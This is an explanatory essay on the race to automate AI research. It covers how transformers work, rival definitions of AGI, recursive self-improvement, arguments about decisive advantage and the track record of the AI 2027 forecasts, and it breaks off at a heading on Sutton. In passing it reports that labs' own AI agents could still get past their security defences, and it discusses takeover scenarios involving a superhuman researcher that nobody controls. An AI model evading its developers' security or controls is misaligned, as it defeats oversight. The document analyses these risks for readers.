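# The race to self-improving AI and whether transformers can reach general intelligence

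## What transformers, general intelligence and self-improving AI mean

The race to self-improving AI is a contest among a few companies to automate AI research, the work of building better AI. These companies, called frontier developers or labs, build the most capable models of their time and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many people in and around the labs think the technology behind today's chatbots can lead to machines with the full range of human abilities. They also expect the first lab whose AI is better than humans at building AI to extend its lead over the others, so they believe any lab that slows down risks being left behind. People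 on different sides of this argument often use the same words for different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

### How a transformer produces text

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers train to predict text, and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set automatically during training. Nearly all leading LLMs use the transformer, a design that a team of mostly Google researchers introduced in 2017. The networks it displaced processed a text word by word and kept a fixed-size summary of everything so far, so by the end of a novel the summary had lost much of the detail of the early chapters (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A transformer keeps a separate record for every piece of the text.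 It can also process all the pieces of a training document at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel and made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

The procedure starts with tokens, short strings of characters that may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and need not mean anything on their own. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean, and adds information about the order of the tokens.

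Attention comes next. Take the word "bat", whose vector at first has features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query, which encodes the kind of context that matters for this token, a key, which encodes what the token has to offer to others, and a value, the information it passes on. To update "bat", the network compares the query of "bat" with the keys of the earlier tokens and of "bat" itself. Each comparison yields one number, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into weights that add up to one. The update is the average of the values under these weights. In symbols, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

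attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the comparison gives scores of 3 for "baseball", 1 for "swung" and 0 for "the", ignoring other tokens. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Most of the information added to "bat" therefore comes from "baseball", and the features associated with the animal become weaker.

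A real model makes many such comparisons in parallel, then passes each vector separately through a small network. Attention and this network together make up a layer. Large models stack dozens of layers or more, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

To write the next token, the model converts the vector at the last position in the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The baseball player swung the", the token "bat" would get most of the probability and "hammer" a little. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

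The parameters do not change while the model writes, so the network retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. Information carries over from one token to the next only through the text so far and stored calculations that the model derives from it. The number of layers is also the same for easy and hard questions, which formally limits what a transformer can compute before it produces its next token.

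### From text predictor to agent

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network text, mostly from the internet, and have it predict each next token. They adjust the parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50 percent chance and 0.11 if it gave 90 percent. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token. Researchers were surprised by how much a model learns this way. Trained only to predict tokens, it can translate, summarise and answer questions.

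Pretraining determines how broad a model's knowledge is, but not whether it follows instructions or performs reliably, as *LLM Training Demystified* (2026), a guide on a software developer's blog, explains. To improve both, developers train the model further on examples of requests and good responses. They also have people rate its outputs, and use the ratings to make the model give the preferred kind of response more often.

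Much of the recent progress comes from another kind of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. No human needs to demonstrate a solution, and the model can arrive at methods that nobody showed it. There is still disagreement about how far the resulting skill carries over to work that no program can mark, such as judging which research question deserves a year's effort.

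This training has also produced reasoning models, which use the same transformer network as before but write a long intermediate text before answering. In that text, a model tries an approach, checks it and may drop it for another. Every token becomes input for the next round of computation, so the model can use the text as scratch paper and run many more rounds on a hard problem than on an easy one.

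The last component is the harness, the software outside the network that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model might write a request, in an agreed format, to run a program. The harness runs the program and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of turns. A model in such a loop is called an agent. The harness can also save notes to a file and load them the next day, which is a partial substitute for the memory that the parameters do not provide.

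The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 percent, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A statement about what transformers can or cannot do therefore needs to specify whether it concerns the bare network or the network plus everything engineers have built around it.

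### Three definitions of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Most of the disagreement is about how close to that full range an AI must come. After the release of Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. Within days, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, called such announcements premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

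Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a very high standard for AGI. He told Big Technology that it means a system capable of "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as stressing, "And I mean all." This standard covers the best that people have done in every field, which is more than any one person can do. It includes devising general relativity, which very few people could do. Hassabis has accordingly proposed an "Einstein Test", described in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which would train a system only on what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive the theory. The standard also rules out systems with glaring gaps. At a summit in New Delhi, in remarks summarised in NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, Hassabis said current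 systems still had gaps in long-term planning, consistency and continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training without losing what was learned before.

Legg prefers a scale that starts with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg's full AGI is close to what Hassabis simply calls AGI, so the two colleagues can give different dates for "AGI" while expecting much the same future.

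Even the lower bar is defined in different ways. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" to mean the median human level on *most* cognitive tasks. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". Elsewhere, Legg wrote of better than typical human performance on "*virtually all*" the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, objected even to that version. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he called it "a subtle redefinition" that moved the goalposts from what he and Legg had discussed in public the year before.

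In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to define AGI with a score instead of adjectives. They define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They derived ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and an AI must score 100 percent to qualify as AGI.

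| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

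These scores are more than a year old and predate Astra, so they are a poor guide to the best current systems. Under the scoring rule, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 already had the full 10 percent for mathematics, and a model that proved theorems no human could prove would get the same mark. A model that stores nothing new can never score above 90 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the rule does not make clear whether a system that performs well only when prompted should count.

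An assistant that could do any ordinary desk job and learn new procedures, but never had an original idea in science, would be a minimal AGI on Legg's scale. It could in principle score 100 percent on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which cover what educated people can commonly do, but it would fail Hassabis's standard. A system that settled famous open problems in mathematics but retained nothing from one week to the next would also fail Hassabis's standard, because of the word "all", and could score at most 90 percent under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It may well pass if the bar is the median human on "most" cognitive tasks. Whether it meets Legg's stricter wording depends on whether remembering last week counts as something people typically do, which it probably does.

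None of the three was meant to measure whether a system can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how. The forgetful mathematician might be very useful in a lab if a harness kept its notes. AI could therefore take over much of AI research before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, or conceivably only afterwards.

### What it means for AI to improve itself

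The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge included that condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

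Good thought such a machine would probably appear in the twentieth century, but none did. He also expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that prediction looks more accurate today.

Good's argument is strongest up to the point where the machine designs a better one. The explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too fast. If each generation of machines gains half as much as the one before, the gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never end, but their sum never passes 2. Good's premises do not rule this out. They also start with a machine that is already superior at everything, so they explain little about the long period, which the labs are in now, when AI does some of the work and people do the rest.

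Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", reserved it for changes that raise a system's capacity to improve further, rather than its performance on a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this history. Both accounts centre on a single program. In a lab, however, AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and data centres together produce the next model, and the current model may never change its own parameters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats recursive improvement more broadly, as a feedback process in which each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. A growing role for AI is not enough to show that such a process is under way.

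In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then does more of the building. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation", and notes that "recursive self-improvement" is often used more narrowly to mean full automation, with no human intervention. One person may therefore say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it is far off, and both may be right. The broad sense is workable if the writer states what humans still do.

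Toner and colleagues distinguish the work of research engineers from that of research scientists. Engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, keep training runs going and build data sets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get scarce compute, the computing power that labs use to train models, run them and test ideas. Automation has gone furthest in engineering. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged, a figure that Salvaggio (2026) cites in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the research Claude did. According to the AI Security Institute, AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

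Some experts at the Georgetown workshop saw this as the start of Good's loop, while others saw it as one more improvement in tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Both descriptions fit partial automation, but removing humans entirely is a much larger step because the work people still do limits the speed of the whole process. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their old pace, one task after another, the process would run at most five times as fast. At 99 percent, the limit would be a hundred times as fast. Without humans, this limit would disappear, but others would remain, such as the compute for experiments and the time they take to run.

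In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the loop, feedback can be strong even with many people still involved, as long as they can evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. A loop without human researchers would still depend on people for chips, electricity and money. Such a loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, but progress could also stay steady or slow down.

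The case for racing therefore depends on whether systems built around transformers can reach AGI, and by whose definition, and on whether the first lab to automate AI research would get ahead of its rivals and stay ahead. It also depends on how the race affects the care developers take and the promises they keep in the meantime.

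## The view that today's technology leads to AGI and rewards the first lab

The case for racing is an argument in five steps:

1. Models become more capable as developers give them more compute and training.
2. Models that excel at coding go on to excel at AI research.
3. Automated AI research yields models that are better at most things, including work far from AI.
4. The gains compound, since each better model speeds up work on the next.
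5. A small early lead therefore becomes a large one.

The main evidence for the claim about compute and training is past progress, which may not continue. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer, and better harnesses. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that all four have worked so far and that capabilities have risen faster than his forecast implied.

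Whether AI that can code can also do AI research depends on what that research consists of. Dean Ball, a policy writer, describes it in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* as mostly a grind for small gains, such as faster software, better training data and minor changes to a model's design. Much of this is software engineering. Ball imagines a lab where 800 people look for gains within the current approach and 200 look for a new one. Both groups write code, run experiments and analyse the results.

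Labs can also measure whether a change worked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that this makes AI research well suited to the persistent search AI has used to solve many open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result holds, whereas a lab can adopt a training recipe without knowing why it works. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a fuzzy goal into a metric that a model cannot game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that error on unseen text is already such a metric for pretraining, and that other metrics, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, would suit any kind of system. His reply is convincing for pretraining but less so for skills such as choosing a research direction, where good and bad choices may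 take months to tell apart.

A system could be superb at AI research and poor at everything else. Patel argues that its work would still improve models at law or medicine because learning algorithms carry over from one field to another. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models are now useful much more widely.

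Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that many sceptics dispute this step. They think the bottleneck is outside the lab, for instance in collecting data on work other than AI research, and that we can learn nothing about it from evidence that a lab has automated its own research. Patel partly answers this with a study, run with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, neither of which requires AI researchers to have expertise in other fields. But this evidence comes from public text, which is plentiful, and much of what a surgeon or a negotiator knows has never been written down.

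How strongly the gains compound depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that a lab's efficiency improves about fourfold a year with human researchers. Ball considers cases in which automated researchers raise the yearly improvement by a fifth, double it or multiply it by ten, and thinks the tenfold case is unlikely. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

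A lab's lead in capability could grow even if its lead in time stayed the same. Suppose a second lab does everything the leader does, three months later. If efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, they are eight times as efficient. For the lead in time to grow too, the leader needs something its rival won't get on reaching the same point, such as the money to buy up scarce chips or the power to stop the rival altogether.

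### Which steps depend on which

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. More compute and training could produce AGI while rival labs stay level, because they buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. Automated research could speed up every lab at once, and the gains could start to compound well before any model reaches AGI. The claim about leads is the most dependent of the five, because it requires both very fast progress and rivals who can't copy or steal what the leader finds.

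An argument with many steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Someone who thinks each of five steps is 80 percent likely, given the steps before it, should put the whole argument at about 33 percent. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims of this kind combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast. A reader can agree that AI will take over most AI research and still doubt that it will happen within a few years.

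### How transformers could find their own successor

On this view, transformers could lead to AGI without reaching it themselves, if models built on them become good enough at AI research to find a design that can. The limits of today's architecture would then delay AGI but not prevent it, and it could still arrive in the next few years even if critics are right about those limits.

Even some doubters take this route seriously. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors and chief technology officer of the Japanese lab Sakana AI, has publicly questioned whether scaling transformers is enough for AGI. Sakana AI (2026) nevertheless describes recursive self-improvement as "a natural option" for finding the next breakthrough. The lab adds that the breakthrough may come from somewhere else, so it wants to protect long-term speculative research.

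Patel's example is the invention of the transformer. Before the 2017 paper, many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and to pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a sustained search through combinations of known ideas might have found it. But a search in 2015 would also have turned up thousands of other combinations that looked promising in small tests, and someone would have had to decide, without hindsight, which ones to test in large, expensive training runs.

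AI agents have so far done only modest work on architecture. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) described an agent that works inside another network's training run. The agent reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, training objective, parameter update rule or architecture. The company tried this on nanochat, a small open-source language model. According to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Google's AI system AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini, the company's own model, by 23 percent, which cut training time by 1 percent. Neither result comes close to replacing the transformer.

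In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark rely less on breakthroughs. They argue that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work that Anthropic's model Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, progress would speed up, because people could spend their time choosing problems while Claude did the rest. Favaro and Clark also think judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. As an early signal of this, they cite internal tests in which newer models suggested better next steps in research than older ones.

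They also concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce that judgement. In one of their three scenarios, judgement does not improve with more compute and data, so progress stalls and can resume only with a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the transformer. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely, mainly because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off yet.

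The concession reveals a weakness in the argument about a successor. If transformers lack the judgement to recognise a better design, they cannot complete the search alone, though people could still complete it with their help. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a lab where each of the 200 researchers looking for new approaches has an army of automated junior colleagues. These researchers could test their ideas much faster. If they have plenty of ideas and too few hours to test them, automation could bring the successor forward by years. It would help far less if they lack good ideas or the compute for large tests. A proven limit on transformers would therefore weaken the case for early AGI without settling it.

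### A decisive advantage for one lab or one country

The idea that the first to succeed could win everything predates the transformer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether anyone gains one depends largely on how the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence compares with the gap between competitors. If the transition takes days or weeks, a project a few months ahead will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

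Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that could produce decades' worth of military technology within a few years. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. The leader might be able to locate a rival's nuclear submarines and shoot down its missiles.

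The Gulf War analogy leaves out the time needed to build and test weapons. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, but the leader in AI would have to turn designs into working equipment before its rival caught up. That takes factories, materials and field tests. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up production but acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow everything down.

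*Situational Awareness* also warns that China could compete. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese AI chips offered only two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, and noted that China had built roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. China could also steal American labs' algorithms or a finished model. The risk that China steals a finished model weakens the rest of the case, because a lead is worth little if it can be erased overnight. Aschenbrenner's answer is strict security at the labs.

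Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control. Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty as fanciful, arguing that each side would have too much to gain by breaking out of it. The advice is therefore for a country to go fast now so that it can slow down later, which works only if the leader does slow down.

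Most of these forecasts remain untested after two years. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post from mid-2026, listed the intelligence explosion and the decisive advantage as pending. The US government had not launched the formal AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027 or 2028, and AI companies' revenue was well below the forecast.

Amodei made the argument more cautiously in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If China could not get millions of advanced chips, Amodei wrote, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models. Amodei was unsure whether this would last, but wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This was a point about countries, made in support of restricting chip sales. It does not show that one American lab could outrun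 another that buys the same chips, as the argument for a race between labs requires.

### "AI 2027" and its record

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the whole argument, told as a month-by-month story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat its American rivals and China's leading lab. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. When the story was published in April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

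The stages have fairly exact definitions, which the team has since adjusted. A lab has an "automated coder", a slightly weaker version of the superhuman coder, when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next stage, "top-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first two definitions depend on what a lab would choose to do, so outsiders may find it hard to tell when a lab has built either system.

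The team, now called the AI Futures Project, graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best model scored 74.5 percent on a standard coding test in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders weight the predictions, and counting each one equally would raise it to 75 percent or more.

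One of the scenario's errors was the size of the leading lab's advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the actual gap between the top American labs was closer to zero to two months. In the same assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo expected the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence to take about a year, and Eli Lifland expected about two years. By Bostrom's reasoning, a rival two months behind would be well into that transition before the leader finished it.

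The scenario's predictions for 2026 varied in accuracy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August, events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They judged the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, to be very accurate, and the chapter on the middle of the year to be less so. In the later chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but they saw no sign of that. They had also expected the leading lab to be secure against criminal hackers and insiders by then, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not meet that standard because their own AI agents could still get past their defences. The prediction that Chinese models would trail by about six months held up well, with one composite benchmark showing a gap of about four months. The largest error they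 reported was in predicting public awareness of AI, as measured by a survey, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

The forecasts for what comes next have swung widely:

| Date of forecast | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for the main events, with later medians |
| December 2025 | Autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
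| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The December figures come from the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the April 2026 date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows cover different milestones and partly different people, so they show the direction of each change better than its size.

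The latest revision followed an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI caused most of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

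There are reasons to discount this revision somewhat. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate was plausible, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and these gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But a model that gave the new figure so little chance may be wrong in ways that filtering cannot fix. They examined possible causes of the error and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations that do not depend on the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

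Other close observers have moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In a discussion published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

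Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty on superintelligence may be necessary, which is close to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They accept nearly every step of the argument for racing, including that an AI able to improve itself would be enormously powerful. But they do not believe that any company is on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share its developers' aims, so the winner of the race would be the first to build a system that nobody controls. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself.

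## The view that transformers will need new ideas to reach AGI

Kokotajlo and the labs he criticises expect today's methods, or something those methods help to find, to lead to AGI. Several prominent researchers doubt this, for different reasons. Some think AGI will have to be built on something other than LLMs. Others think LLMs are a sound base that lacks one or two important parts. Press reports often conflate the two claims. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote that two experts at the World Economic Forum in January had asserted that LLMs "are not a path to human-level intelligence". Yann LeCun had said that, but Demis Hassabis had made the much weaker claim that AGI would not come from models built exactly like today's.

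If LLMs are a dead end, a lead in building them may be worth little once somebody finds the right approach. But if they need an addition, the leading labs are probably in the best position to make it, because they already have the models and the compute to test it.

### LeCun on prediction and world models

LeCun, who won a Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after twelve years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He argues that the way LLMs make predictions doesn't work for video. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun said nobody can represent a distribution over everything that may happen next, because "it's basically an infinite list of possibilities". The Decoder reports his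 view that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for 20 years because the world is too messy. A driver, for example, needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, but not how each leaf beside the road will move.

LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what the system's actions would cause. People plan by predicting consequences, and LeCun said at Davos that he could not imagine agentic systems without this ability.

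He supports the argument by comparing the data that LLMs and children learn from. An LLM might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve, roughly as much data as the largest LLMs train on, and understands gravity and object permanence. The Decoder gives the nerve's capacity as 20 megabytes per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours would have taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, ten times the stated total. Both figures count raw signal, most of which repeats what the eye sent a moment earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about how efficiently children learn, but better evidence that text leaves out much of what they learn from.

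LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns an observation x into a list of numbers that represents it. A second network, the predictor P, takes that representation and an action a, and predicts the representation of the next observation y. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

so the system never has to predict pixels, and the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict. An encoder that gave every observation the same representation would have no error at all and would be useless, so the training method has to prevent that. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

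V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. This was a real success with so little robot data, though the tasks were simple. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are themselves transformers, so LeCun's proposal replaces token prediction and could succeed without replacing the transformer.

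Brown replied that simple rules can produce complex results at sufficient scale, as evolution did by selecting for offspring. He pointed to Math Olympiad problems that models had solved without seeing them in training, and to internal circuits for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

Later events have favoured Brown on software and mathematics. In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that errors in generated text accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 37 percent after 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. The formula assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, but reasoning models often do. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven port of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, to another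 programming language in under two weeks. That would have been impossible if errors accumulated as the formula predicts. The port also casts doubt on LeCun's remark about agents, because either LLMs have learned to predict the consequences of their actions well enough for software, or software does not require it.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that LLMs do well at coding and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korean report, he noted that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. His overall view has not changed. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called LLMs a dead end in July, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026)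 reports that he repeated in late November that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The phrase "text alone" makes that last claim easier to defend, since leading models also train on images and sound. A fairer test would be whether a robot controlled by an LLM-based system could learn to clear an unfamiliar kitchen, or to drive, after a few hours' practice. Success would count strongly against LeCun. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his other criterion, that a system shows intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training. Strong results on that would also count strongly against him, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the goal for itself, already look like such evidence.

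His concession about coding matters to the argument about racing because it leaves open the possibility that LLMs will help find their own successor.

### Sutton on goals and learning from experience

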